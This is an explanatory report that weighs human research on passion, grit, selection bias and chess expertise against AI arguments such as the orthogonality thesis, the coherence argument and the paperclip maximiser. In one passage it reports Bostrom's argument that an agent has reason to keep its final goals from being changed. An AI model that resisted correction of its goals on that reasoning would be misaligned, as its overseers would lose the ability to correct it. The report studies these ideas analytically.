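# Human evidence on whether extreme goal fixation accompanies high capability

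## The question and the AI arguments behind it

Goal fixation is devotion to one goal. It can mean working long hours, giving up other interests, carrying on against the evidence, or keeping the same aim for decades. Psychologists have studied all of these under names such as passion, grit and workaholism, mostly to understand success and well-being. Their findings also bear on whether minds that are very good at getting things done tend to have a single aim.

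Two familiar pictures of high ability suggest opposite answers. One is the single-minded genius, such as the mathematician who forgets to eat or the athlete who gives up everything else and becomes a champion. In this picture, great ability accompanies narrow devotion, perhaps because the devotion produces the ability. The other is the flexible mind, which learns many things, has many interests, and drops a plan or even a goal when circumstances change. Some definitions of intelligence include this flexibility. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes one that describes an intelligent agent as "flexible to changing environments and changing goals".

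The question matters in AI theory because arguments about advanced AI often involve an agent with one goal. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Two lines of reasoning support such examples, the orthogonality thesis and the coherence argument. Both concern agents in general, and people are the generally intelligent agents that researchers have studied for by far the longest time.

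### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A search for the best plan works the same way whether the aim is to cure a disease or to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold very complex goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

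Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, supports the idea with a thought experiment. Aliens offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would remember to grow food and do research along the way. An agent that wanted the paperclips themselves could therefore use the same reasoning as people who wanted the payment.

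The philosopher Armstrong begins *General Purpose Intelligence* with scientists and mathematicians, the stereotype of high intelligence in humans. He notes that their politics and ethics have been "all over the map": Oppenheimer was on the left and von Neumann on the right, while Darwin was humanitarian and Newton vindictive. These are a few famous names, not a sample, and Armstrong treats them only as a hint. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, since some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are too complex for any agent to use. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any goal outside those exceptions. He expressly does not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely.

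That restriction separates two claims. The existence claim is that an agent with high intelligence and some given goal is possible. The correlation claim is that, among the agents that actually arise, intelligence gives no information about goals. The correlation claim is much stronger and does not follow from the existence claim. A two-metre-tall jockey is possible, for example, but height still helps predict who becomes a jockey. The name of the thesis makes the two claims easy to confuse, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Bostrom makes only the existence claim, and adds in a footnote that a logically possible combination may not be easy to build in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the thesis as the absence of any "intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals", which fits either claim, but it concludes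 only that high intelligence does not guarantee that a trained system will care about human welfare.

Critics tend to target the correlation claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that the two developed together in evolved creatures, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect some relationship between intelligence and goals in animals and people, but a weaker reason to think that a mind with another history could not combine them differently.

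Human data therefore bear differently on the two claims. One brilliant monomaniac would be enough to show that high intelligence and a single goal can go together, and well-rounded geniuses, however many, would not disprove it. The correlation claim can be tested with ordinary statistics, but only within the human range. Bostrom describes human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of possible minds, so a pattern found among humans may not hold for other minds.

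The orthogonality thesis is about *which* goals an agent has, whereas goal fixation is about *how* an agent holds a goal. For example, two people can both want to cure malaria, but only one of them may be so fixated on it that they have stopped seeing friends.

### The coherence argument

The coherence argument starts from the cost of inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) follows such a person through three swaps:

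1. The person is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays one penny to have pineapple instead.
2. The seller offers onion in place of pineapple at no charge, and the person accepts.
3. The seller offers mushroom in place of onion at no charge, and the person accepts again.

The person now has the original slice and one penny less, and the seller can start again. Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump. In Gustafsson's version (*Money-Pump Arguments*, 2022), a dean charges a newly hired professor $20 for each of three swaps between job contracts, so the professor pays $60 to end up with the original contract.

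Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the simple version, since a person who reasons backwards from the last offer takes the pineapple and refuses the onion. He then rearranges the offers so that the person's circular preferences lead to a loss even with foresight. In the pizza example, the seller first proposes that the person pay a penny to keep the mushroom slice and end the bargaining. If the person refuses, the seller offers onion for mushroom, and if the person refuses again, pineapple for mushroom. At the last offer the person would take the pineapple. Foreseeing this, they would take the onion at the second offer, because they prefer onion to pineapple. So at the first offer they are choosing between getting onion and paying a penny to keep mushroom. They prefer mushroom even at that price, so they pay, although they could have kept the slice for nothing by refusing all three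 offers.

Writers on AI safety have built a general argument on cases like these. It uses a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An agent maximises *expected* utility if it always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. *There are no coherence theorems* sets out the argument in order to attack it. Theorems supposedly show that an agent whose choices do not fit this pattern is liable to end up with a worse outcome, by its own standards, than it could have had. A sufficiently advanced agent will avoid such losses, so it will act as if it were maximising a single utility function.

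The objection is to the supposed theorems. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, proves that an agent's choices fit expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it does not address exploitation. One of the axioms, completeness, requires the agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. People often do neither. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar, but if they were exactly indifferent, the dollar would decide it. An agent with such gaps in its preferences can avoid money pumps that exploit them by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and it still has no utility function. Gustafsson, however, defends completeness as a requirement of rationality. The objection also does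 not apply to circular preferences, so the pizza buyer still loses the penny.

Even if the coherence argument succeeds, it does not lead to fixation. A utility function can contain any number of goals. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of a trader, Alice, who values several kinds of fruit. She begins with 8 apples and 1 orange, gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, gives 1 orange for 2 apples, and gives another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples down with nothing to show for it. Alice does not need to stop caring about oranges. She needs a steady exchange rate. If an apple is worth 1 unit to her, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, her utility is

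U = (1 × apples) + (2 × oranges) + (0.5 × plums),

and trades that respect these values will not leave her short. She could add friendship and sleep to the sum. She could also value each extra orange less than the one before, in which case she would spread her efforts over many goods. A coherent agent may still pour everything into one good if that good is always the best value, but then the prices and the shape of the function are responsible, and consistency alone is not. Whether actual AI models are single-minded is a separate dispute, in which Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, takes the view that they are not.

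### Four parts of goal fixation

The word "fixation" covers at least four things that researchers can measure separately. A firefighter rescuing people from a burning building shows how some of them can be present without the others. In Maryland Today's *New book asks us to confront extremism in the world and ourselves*, the psychologist Arie Kruglanski uses this case as an example of extremity that an emergency requires.

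| Part | Meaning | The firefighter |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How much time and energy a person gives the goal | Very high |
| Exclusivity | How far the person drops or suppresses other goals for it | Very high: hunger, comfort and the evening's plans all wait |
| Rigidity | How far pursuit continues when evidence favours stopping or changing method | Low: if the stairs are on fire, the firefighter tries a window |
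| Duration | How long the person keeps the same goal | Perhaps an hour |

Someone who has sung in the same choir every Thursday for thirty years has nearly the opposite profile, with long duration but little sign of the other features.

Psychological theories often combine the parts. Kruglanski's account of extremism centres on exclusivity. *Ambition and extreme behavior*, which draws on it, contrasts a balanced state, in which a person meets all their basic needs, with one in which a single need dominates and the person sacrifices others to it. It cites a finding that people who reported more workaholism were less satisfied with family, friends and community. Duration also features in the theory, and *The absorption-addiction model of celebrity worship* notes that the imbalance may last longer in some people than in others. Research on passion adds the other two parts. According to *The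 role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism*, passion for a cause involves a significant investment of time and energy, and its obsessive form also involves rigidity and the neglect of unrelated activities. A single questionnaire score can therefore mix three of the four parts, and a link between that score and success might come from any of them.

Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals as they are, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. He adds that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. The imagined paperclip maximiser is thus extreme in the exclusivity and duration of its goal, but not at all rigid about method. A person who repeats a failing method for twenty years is also fixated, but does not much resemble that agent.

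### Intelligence, achievement and capability

"High capability" also needs to be distinguished from general intelligence and achievement. In psychology, general intelligence is what varied mental tests measure in common. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on puzzles and mental arithmetic, and an IQ-type score estimates the shared element. Achievement is a record of success in a field, such as prizes, patents or titles, and it depends on effort, health, money, teachers and luck as well as intelligence. The AI arguments concern capability, which is the power to bring about outcomes across many situations.

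Writers on AI often use "intelligence" for what this report calls capability. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) condenses dozens of earlier definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus. Under this definition, a highly capable agent must be broadly competent, since an agent that succeeds in only one setting scores poorly. But its aims can still be narrow. The paperclip maximiser would need to understand metallurgy, finance and human psychology, all for the sake of paperclips. The images of the single-minded genius and the broad, flexible mind therefore differ more in how many things a capable mind cares about than in how much it can do.

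No study of people measures capability directly. An IQ score leaves out whatever turns ability into results, and a record of achievement usually covers one field. The two measures can also support different conclusions. If champions are more fixated than other people but no more intelligent than their rivals, fixation looks like a way of turning ordinary talent into success in one field. But if IQ scores rise with fixation, then fixation is also linked to intelligence.

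### Reading a correlation

Most of the human evidence comes as a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. An r of 0 means no straight-line relationship. Squaring r gives the shared variance, which is the proportion of the differences between people on one measure that goes with differences on the other, so an r of 0.10 means 1% shared variance and an r of 0.50 means 25%.

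If you pick two people at random, the one with the higher IQ will also have more of some trait half the time when r = 0. This rises to about 53% of the time when r = 0.10 and about 67% when r = 0.50, if both measures follow a bell curve. An r of 0.10 may matter across a whole population, but it is almost useless for guessing about an individual.

A correlation does not show which measure affects the other, or whether something else affects both. Unreliable questionnaires bring it closer to zero. It measures only straight-line relationships, so it can miss a curve, for example if moderate devotion helped and extreme devotion hurt. Studying only successful people can also make the correlation misleading, because of a selection effect.

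The picture of the single-minded genius would gain support if exclusivity and rigidity rose with general intelligence, and if the highest achievers had given up more of their other pursuits than their less successful peers. High intensity alone would settle little, because people with broad interests can also work hard. The picture of the broad, flexible mind would gain support if more intelligent people had wider interests and changed course more readily when a method failed, and if top performers kept up serious pursuits outside their field. Correlations near zero on all four parts would favour neither picture and would match what the correlation claim predicts, at least among humans.

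## How studying only successful people distorts the picture

Most people know the single-minded genius from biographies. One biography can be enough to support the claim that some highly capable people are extremely fixated on a goal. But even many biographies are poor evidence that fixation and capability are correlated, because biographers rarely write about people who were just as obsessed but achieved little.

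### The missing failures

Suppose 10,000 people set out to become great mathematicians and 100 succeed. Biographers find that 60 of the 100 were obsessed with their work. Whether obsession helped depends on how many of the original 10,000 were obsessed, as these invented figures show:

| Obsessed people among the 10,000 | Success rate of the obsessed | Success rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.4% |
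| 6,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 9,000 | 0.7% | 4% |

Obsession looks like a great advantage in the top row, makes no difference in the middle row and does harm in the bottom row. The same 100 biographies are consistent with all three rows, and nobody has counted the obsessed people who failed.

Studying only successful people introduces what statisticians call survivorship bias. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026) illustrates it with a diagram of bullet holes on aircraft. The holes cluster in certain places because planes hit elsewhere did not survive.

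Retelling makes the distortion worse because writers more often repeat striking stories, and a mathematician who forgot to eat makes a better story than one who went home at six. The outcome also affects how writers describe persistence, so they might call ten years on one problem dedication if the person solved it and stubbornness if they did not.

### How selection creates a correlation

Even if every prize-winner took accurate tests of ability and fixation, the correlation between the two scores could be badly misleading, because both traits may have helped these people win.

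In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey describes how the shorter players on his college volleyball team consistently jumped higher. Height and jumping ability are unrelated in the general population. But short people who do not jump well do not get into a competitive team, so the short players on the team are good jumpers.

This is Berkson's paradox, named after Joseph Berkson, a medical statistician who described it in 1946. Some doctors at the time were removing gall bladders to treat diabetes because they thought the two diseases were related. Berkson showed that two unrelated conditions could appear linked in hospital records. In Downey's simplified version, 1% of people have diabetes and 3% have an inflamed gall bladder, independently of each other. Either condition gives a person a 5% chance of being in hospital, compared with 1% for people with neither. Among the patients, about 6% of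 diabetics have an inflamed gall bladder, compared with 13% of the others, because a patient without diabetes is more likely to be there for another reason, such as an inflamed gall bladder.

The effect is also called collider bias because, in a diagram of causes, the arrows from height and jumping ability collide at "makes the team". Looking only at people who made the team creates a correlation between height and jumping ability.

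### A worked example

In a simple model, ability (A) and fixation (F) are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. On an IQ scale it is 15 points.) Success is the sum, S = A + F, and a researcher studies only the top 1% on S.

Each trait has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent traits add up, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The top 1% of any bell curve starts 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and its members are 2.67 above on average. The selected people therefore have an average S of 2.67 × √2, or about 3.77. Half of this comes from each trait, so they average about 1.9 on both ability and fixation, higher than about 97% of the population on each.

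The correlation takes one more step. Let D = A − F, the gap between a person's two traits. D also has a variance of 2, and it is independent of S, so picking people by S leaves the variance of D unchanged. The variance of S falls sharply, because the top 1% of a bell curve keeps only 9.7% of the original variance, which leaves 0.194. Covariance (Cov) is correlation before rescaling to the range from −1 to 1, and

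Var(S) = Var(A) + Var(F) + 2 Cov(A, F)

Var(D) = Var(A) + Var(F) − 2 Cov(A, F).

A and F are equally variable in the selected group, so their correlation there is

r = (Var(S) − Var(D)) / (Var(S) + Var(D)) = (0.194 − 2) / (0.194 + 2) = −0.82.

Among the selected people, two traits that are unrelated in the population have a strong negative correlation. The cut-off for S is 3.29, and most of the selected people are only a little above it, so those with more of one trait tend to have less of the other. A person of average ability needs a fixation score of at least 3.29 to be selected, which about one person in 2,000 has. A person with an ability score of 3 needs only 0.29, which nearly 40% of people have.

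Now suppose that ability and fixation really do go together in the population, with r = 0.30. The variance of S is then 2.6 and that of D is 1.4. Selection cuts the variance of S to 0.252, and

r = (0.252 − 1.4) / (0.252 + 1.4) = −0.69.

Among the elite, the correlation is strongly negative, even though it is positive in the population as a whole. By the same formula, the population correlation would have to be 0.82 for the correlation among the elite to be zero.

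So if fixation helps people succeed, champions can be far more fixated than other people even if fixation has nothing to do with ability. And if the most gifted champions are the least fixated, the same need not be true of people in general.

The example assumes that fixation helps people succeed. If part of it, such as rigidity, makes success less likely, selection has the opposite effect. Rigid people need exceptional ability to succeed, so the most able members of the elite will tend to be the most rigid. Selection could therefore produce the picture of the single-minded genius even if ability and rigidity are unrelated in the general population.

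Real careers also depend on luck, money and health, which weakens the effect. If a third independent factor counts as much as each of the two traits, the correlation between the traits in the top 1% is −0.43, and the average on each is about 1.5 standard deviations above the population mean.

Downey finds the same reversal in the scores of about 1,400 young Americans who took the SAT, a college admissions test. Their verbal and maths scores had a correlation of 0.73. Among the 95 with a total of at least 1320, a stand-in for students admitted to an elite university, the correlation was −0.33. With a cut-off of about 1200 it was close to zero, so the strictness of the filter can determine whether two skills appear positively related, negatively related or unrelated.

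Research on expertise has the same weakness. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* combines simulations with records of chess players and athletes followed over time. It finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor of success among world-class adults. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reports a negative link between early and peak performance. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), objects that selection could produce this link.

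### Range restriction and the extremes

Range restriction can also distort a study's results. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* (Kell and Wai, 2019) defines it as a measure varying less in the sample than in the population of interest. It often makes a relationship look weaker than it is. For example, professional basketball players are mostly very tall, but among them height has a trivial and sometimes negative correlation with performance.

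If two measures follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.50, the correlation is about 0.23 among people in the top tenth on one of them, and 0.18 among those in the top 1%. Selecting people on one measure can shrink a correlation almost to nothing but cannot reverse it. The correlation can reverse only if people are selected on something that both measures influence, such as admission to a team. Both effects can distort studies of grit among students who have passed a demanding admissions process.

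Range restriction may partly explain why fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, correlates less strongly with chess skill among ranked players than among unranked ones. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between cognitive ability and chess skill. For fluid reasoning, the correlation was 0.32 in samples of unranked players and 0.14 in samples of ranked ones. The psychologist Anders Ericsson instead attributed results like this to experts acquiring specialised skills that gradually replace general ability. The difference fits either explanation.

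Even in a complete sample, the people at the extreme of one trait are rarely those at the extreme of another. *Why the tails come apart* notes that the fastest servers in tennis are not the very best players, although a fast serve helps. The essay shows that this can happen without any hidden tradeoff, such as neglecting the rest of one's game to perfect the serve. On a scatter plot, two correlated traits form a tilted ellipse with a rounded far end, so the point furthest to the right is not the highest.

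For everyone who is at least 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are about 43 people who are at least 3 above. Someone in that larger group will probably have more of whatever else success requires, and so be more successful. If two traits have a correlation of 0.50, a person 4 standard deviations above average on one is on average only 2 above on the other, and only about 13% of people in the top 1% on one are also in the top 1% on the other.

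Fixation and ability could therefore have a solid positive correlation even if the most fixated people were not the most able. A study finding that the most fixated people were not the most able would not be evidence that extreme fixation does damage.

### Young chess players

*Does Chess Need Intelligence?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2007), a study of 57 children at four school chess clubs in Oxfordshire, shows how much the choice of sample can matter. The researchers estimated each child's IQ from four subtests of a standard intelligence test, and the total hours the child had spent on chess from interviews, parent questionnaires and about half a year of diaries. These hours reflect both intensity and duration, but they do not show whether a child gave up anything else for chess.

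Twenty-three of the children, all boys, formed an elite group that regularly played in competitions. Their mean IQ was 133, compared with 114 for the other children, and they had typically spent about 630 hours on chess, compared with about 80. Bilalić and colleagues tested the whole sample on chess rules and puzzles to measure skill, and also used official tournament ratings for the elite group.

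| Correlation | All 57 children | The 23 elite players |
|---|---|---|
| IQ and practice | +0.44 | −0.44 |
| IQ and chess skill | +0.55 | −0.51 |
| Practice and chess skill | +0.90 | +0.69 |

Across all the children, the brighter ones practised chess more and played better. Among the competitors, the brighter ones practised less and played worse, so studying only that group would have reversed both findings.

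The worked example predicts this reversal in the link between IQ and practice. The elite group was well above the others in both, but a boy with an average IQ could hardly reach that level without a great deal of practice. Bilalić and colleagues similarly suggest that the less intelligent players in the elite group had to practice more to compensate.

Selection is a less complete explanation for the negative link between IQ and rating. In the simple model, choosing people by skill weakens the correlation between ability and skill but does not make it negative. Part of the link comes from practice, because the brighter competitors had practiced less. After the researchers allowed for practice and age, the remaining negative effect of IQ was small and not statistically significant. The link also depended on how skill was measured. On the test of rules and puzzles, the correlation between IQ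 and skill in the elite group was only −0.21, which was not significant.

Range restriction seems to have played little part, because IQ varied almost as much among the competitors as among the other children. The group's small size is a larger concern. With 23 boys, a correlation of −0.44 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.72 to −0.03, so the true value could be strongly negative or almost zero. The whole sample was also unusual, with an average IQ of 122, and included only children who had chosen to join a chess club.

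### Designs that avoid the problem

The most direct remedy is to sample people without regard to success. A survey of the general population can measure intelligence and fixation in people who won prizes, people who gave up and people who never entered a competition. Within a single field, complete records can also include people who didn't succeed. *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) compares two databases of chess ratings. The International Chess Federation's database at first included only master-level players, so it leaves out everyone who quit before becoming good enough to enter it. The German federation's database includes all its members from the start of their careers. One study that used the international database put the peak age for chess at about 43, although earlier work had put it at about 35. Vaci and colleagues argue that the restricted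 range affected the later estimate. The German records still cover only people who joined the federation.

Another option is to select people in childhood and follow them into adulthood. Kell and Wai point to the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that identified children by their SAT scores at 12 or 13 and followed them for decades. Of those in the top 1%, 24% earned doctorates and 5% obtained patents. In a separate cohort from the top 0.01%, the figures were 44% and 15%. The share with a journal article did not rise as neatly. Every comparison includes the people who achieved nothing notable. A similar study of fixation would measure how exclusive and rigid children's interests were before anyone knew who would succeed. It would also have to keep track of those who lost interest, because losing touch with them would bring back the selection effect.

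Experiments avoid selection bias by assigning people to groups at random. A researcher might tell half the participants to stay with one method and let the others switch, then compare how many problems each group solves. Differences in ability should balance out between the groups, so a gap in the results would show the effect of rigidity. But researchers can't assign people to a ten-year obsession, and finding out whether more intelligent people tend to be more rigid requires a sample of the general population, because the experiment measures only how rigidity affects performance.

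## Obsessive passion and the suppression of other goals

Exclusivity is the hardest of the four parts of goal fixation to find in psychological data, because few researchers record what people give up. Research on passion comes closest to doing so. Much of it uses the dualistic model of passion, which distinguishes two ways of loving an activity. People with harmonious passion control the activity and fit it in with the rest of their lives. Those with obsessive passion feel compelled to pursue it, and it conflicts with the rest of their lives. If people succeed by dropping their other goals, obsessive passion should predict achievement better than harmonious passion does.

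### Two ways of loving an activity

*Les Passions de l'Âme* (Vallerand, Blanchard and colleagues, 2003) defines passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that people like, find important, and put time and energy into. Over time the activity becomes part of a person's identity, so that someone who plays the guitar comes to see themselves as "a guitar player". The type of passion depends on how this happens. Harmonious passion develops when a person takes up the activity freely and values it without conditions. Obsessive passion develops when something else, such as self-esteem or other people's approval, comes to depend on the activity, or when the excitement it brings becomes uncontrollable.

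For example, one child might play the violin because she likes it, and her parents would be just as happy if she took up football. Another might like it just as much but notice that his parents are warmest after a good concert. On this theory, he is more likely than she is to become an adult who can't take a week off.

*On the Development of Harmonious and Obsessive Passion* (Mageau, Vallerand and colleagues, 2009) provides some evidence for this account. It studied nearly 200 high school students in a compulsory music class who had never played before. By the end of the term, 36% had developed a passion for music. Within that group, students whose parents and teachers supported their freedom to choose had more harmonious passion and less obsessive passion. The study was observational, so other differences between families could explain the result.

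To measure the two types, Vallerand and colleagues asked 539 college students to think of an activity dear to them and rate 34 statements about it from 1 to 7. They kept the 14 statements that best separated the two types, seven for each. The harmonious items include "This activity is in harmony with the other activities in my life" and "This activity allows me to live a variety of experiences". The obsessive items include "I cannot live without it" and "I have almost an obsessive feeling for this activity".

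Everyone receives a score on both scales, and in this sample the two scores correlated at 0.46. People who care a great deal about an activity tend to score fairly high on both. Researchers therefore often report partial correlations, which estimate how one type of passion relates to an outcome among people with the same score on the other type.

The results match three parts of goal fixation reasonably well. The figures for rigidity are ordinary correlations from a separate study of cyclists, and the others are partial correlations from the student sample.

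| Part of fixation | What the researchers measured | Harmonious passion | Obsessive passion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Time and energy invested | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Exclusivity | Conflict with other activities | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Rigidity | Still cycling in a Montréal winter | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Duration | Months spent in the activity | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Both types of passion involve intensity, and neither has much to do with duration. Obsessive passion stands out for exclusivity and rigidity.

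The cycling study separates rigidity from intensity unusually well. Vallerand and colleagues recruited 59 recreational cyclists in August and contacted them again in February, when the roads were icy and the average temperature was about −13°C. Seventeen were still cycling. In the summer, these 17 had cycled about as many hours a week as the others (9.7 compared with 9.6) and had reported about the same harmonious passion, but their obsessive passion had averaged 4.5 out of 7, compared with 2.8 for the others. Vallerand and colleagues call cycling in these conditions rigid persistence. This stretches the term, since a cyclist with studded tyres may have weighed the risk and accepted it.

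Gambling is a clearer example of persisting despite the evidence. Vallerand and colleagues compared 71 regular visitors to the Montréal Casino with 75 gamblers who had just signed papers asking the casino to bar them. The self-excluded gamblers averaged 5.1 on obsessive passion, compared with 2.9 for the regulars, and the groups did not differ significantly in harmonious passion. However, the self-excluded gamblers were describing how they had felt before deciding to quit, and that decision may have affected their memories.

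Their request to be barred also shows that they still had other goals. They wanted to keep their money or their families, so they acted against their own urge to gamble. By contrast, the single-minded agent in the AI arguments has no competing goal that would give it a reason to ask for help.

The questionnaire may miss people who are completely single-minded, because conflict requires at least two goals. A mathematician who has lost all interest in friends, food and holidays would feel little conflict, and could truthfully agree that mathematics was in harmony with the few other activities left. People who score high on obsessive passion have a main goal that crowds out other goals they still have.

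Harmonious passion does not always bring open-mindedness either. *Passionately motivated reasoning*, a thesis from the University of Manitoba, reports that people with more harmonious passion were more biased in choosing which information to look at. It suggests that they may become defensive when someone questions their decision to take up the activity.

### Practice and performance

Vallerand and colleagues thought in 2003 that obsessive passion might be necessary for the highest levels of performance. International experts typically need at least ten years of daily practice, and perhaps only an obsessed person would put up with this. But they also thought harmonious passion might help, by improving concentration and protecting people from injury and staleness.

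*The psychology of passion* (Curran, Hill and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 94 studies. The table gives some of its average correlations, which are not adjusted for the other type of passion. Deliberate practice is practice designed to improve performance, and flow is complete absorption in a task.

| Outcome | Harmonious passion | Obsessive passion |
|---|---|---|
| Objective performance | 0.10 | 0.09 |
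| Deliberate practice | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Hours per week | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Concentration | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rumination | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Conflict with the rest of life | −0.16 | 0.32 |

People with more obsessive passion spend more hours on their activity, but they do no more deliberate practice than people with harmonious passion. They concentrate less well, keep thinking about the activity while doing other things, and report more conflict with the rest of their lives. On average, they perform about as well.

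The performance figures come from only six studies with 1,121 participants. The "objective" measures are grades, game scores, coaches' assessments and appraisals by other people, all of which measure achievement. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the average, is 0.04 to 0.17 for harmonious passion and −0.07 to 0.25 for obsessive passion. If the true average for obsessive passion were 0.25, the more obsessive of two randomly chosen people would perform better about 58% of the time, compared with about 48% if it were −0.07. For obsessive passion, the data are therefore compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or slight harm.

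The interval is so wide mainly because results differed between the six studies, not because there were too few participants. A single study of 1,121 people that found a correlation of 0.09 would have an interval of about 0.03 to 0.15. Curran and colleagues estimate that 82% of the variation in their results for obsessive passion reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, compared with about 10% for harmonious passion. Obsessive passion probably helps in some settings and not in others, so the average doesn't describe any of them very well.

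The average correlations with performance are almost identical for harmonious and obsessive passion. Only the interval for harmonious passion excludes zero, but that is not enough to conclude that harmonious passion improves performance and obsessive passion does not. When Curran and colleagues adjusted each type of passion for the other, the correlations fell to 0.06 and 0.07, and both intervals included zero.

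The type of activity is one possible reason for the disagreement. After adjustment for harmonious passion, obsessive passion correlated with performance at 0.13 in sport, the performing arts and leisure, 0.07 in education and −0.09 at work. Curran and colleagues suggest that compulsive effort suits sport and the arts better than it suits a job. This is plausible, but the work and education figures each come from a single study. The work study also appears to be the only one of the six from a country that the researchers class as collectivist, meaning that people there tend to put the group before the individual. The negative result could therefore reflect the job, the culture or something else about that sample.

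Unpublished studies might also change the result. When Curran and colleagues used a standard method to estimate the missing results, the adjusted correlation between obsessive passion and performance fell from 0.07 to −0.06. The method is unreliable with so few studies, but a shift this large shows that the original estimate is weak evidence.

Obsessive people practise a lot but don't do better, and *On the role of passion in performance* (Vallerand et al., 2007) offers a possible explanation from two studies, one of them with drama students. Both harmonious and obsessive passion predicted deliberate practice, which in turn predicted better performance. Obsessive passion also predicted concerns about how one compares with other people. Some of these concerns seemed to help performance and others to harm it, so their overall effect could be small. Harmonious passion was associated with greater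 well-being in both studies, whereas obsessive passion was unrelated to well-being in one and negatively related to it in the other.

### Passion at work

*Passion at Work* (Pollack, Ho and colleagues, 2020) could draw on many more studies of jobs than Curran and colleagues could five years earlier, and it found a clearer advantage for harmonious passion.

| Outcome at work | Harmonious passion | Obsessive passion |
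|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) | 0.11 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Hours per week | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Burnout | −0.53 | 0.38 |

Pollack and colleagues estimate the correlation between obsessive passion and performance from 11 samples with 2,773 people. As before, the average is small and uncertain, and the differences between workplaces are large. After correcting for unreliable questionnaires, they estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.18 and 0.44 in 80% of settings. The most obsessive workers may therefore do somewhat worse than their colleagues in some jobs and considerably better in others. They conclude that obsessive passion is not always bad for work, and call for research on when it helps.

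The stronger result for harmonious passion may partly reflect how performance was measured. Pollack and colleagues put all kinds of performance into one category. Curran and colleagues analysed people's ratings of their own performance separately, and found correlations of 0.25 with harmonious passion and 0.16 with obsessive passion, both higher than the corresponding correlations for objective performance. People who enjoy their work may rate their own performance more generously.

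More recent meta-analyses do not settle the question, because they concentrate on entrepreneurs. Zhao and Liu, in *Entrepreneurial Passion*, compared the dualistic questionnaire with one that measures passion for particular roles, such as inventing products or founding companies. The role questionnaire was better at predicting some outcomes, but not performance. *Meta-analytic review, synthesis, and directions for the future of entrepreneurial passion research* (2025) also divides passion by role. It provides no new estimate for obsessive passion, because an entrepreneur's passion for a role such as inventing can be either harmonious or obsessive.

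Across these studies, pursuing a goal intensely is more consistently associated with good results than pursuing it to the exclusion of others. Both types of passion go with more deliberate practice. Obsessive passion is distinguished by its conflict with the rest of a person's life, and that conflict brings no consistent improvement in results. Most of these studies covered ordinary students, workers and hobbyists, so they provide little evidence about the very top of a field, where a small advantage might decide who wins.

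### How one goal pushes out others

Anyone who pursues a goal must ignore other goals for a while. James Shah, Ron Friedman and Arie Kruglanski called this goal shielding in 2002. They proposed that when people think about a goal they are committed to, they automatically become less able to bring competing goals to mind. A student revising for an exam would be less likely to think of the gym.

The experiments measured reaction times. Participants named some of their own goals, and a word for one of these goals then flashed on a screen too briefly for them to notice. Participants were slower to recognise words for their other goals after this word than after a neutral one. The effect was stronger in people who were more committed to the first goal. It was weaker when the other goal would help with the first, as when a student exercises in order to study better. People who shielded their goals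 more from competing ones in this way also tended to make better progress on them. Psychologists have struggled to replicate many experiments that use hidden words, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

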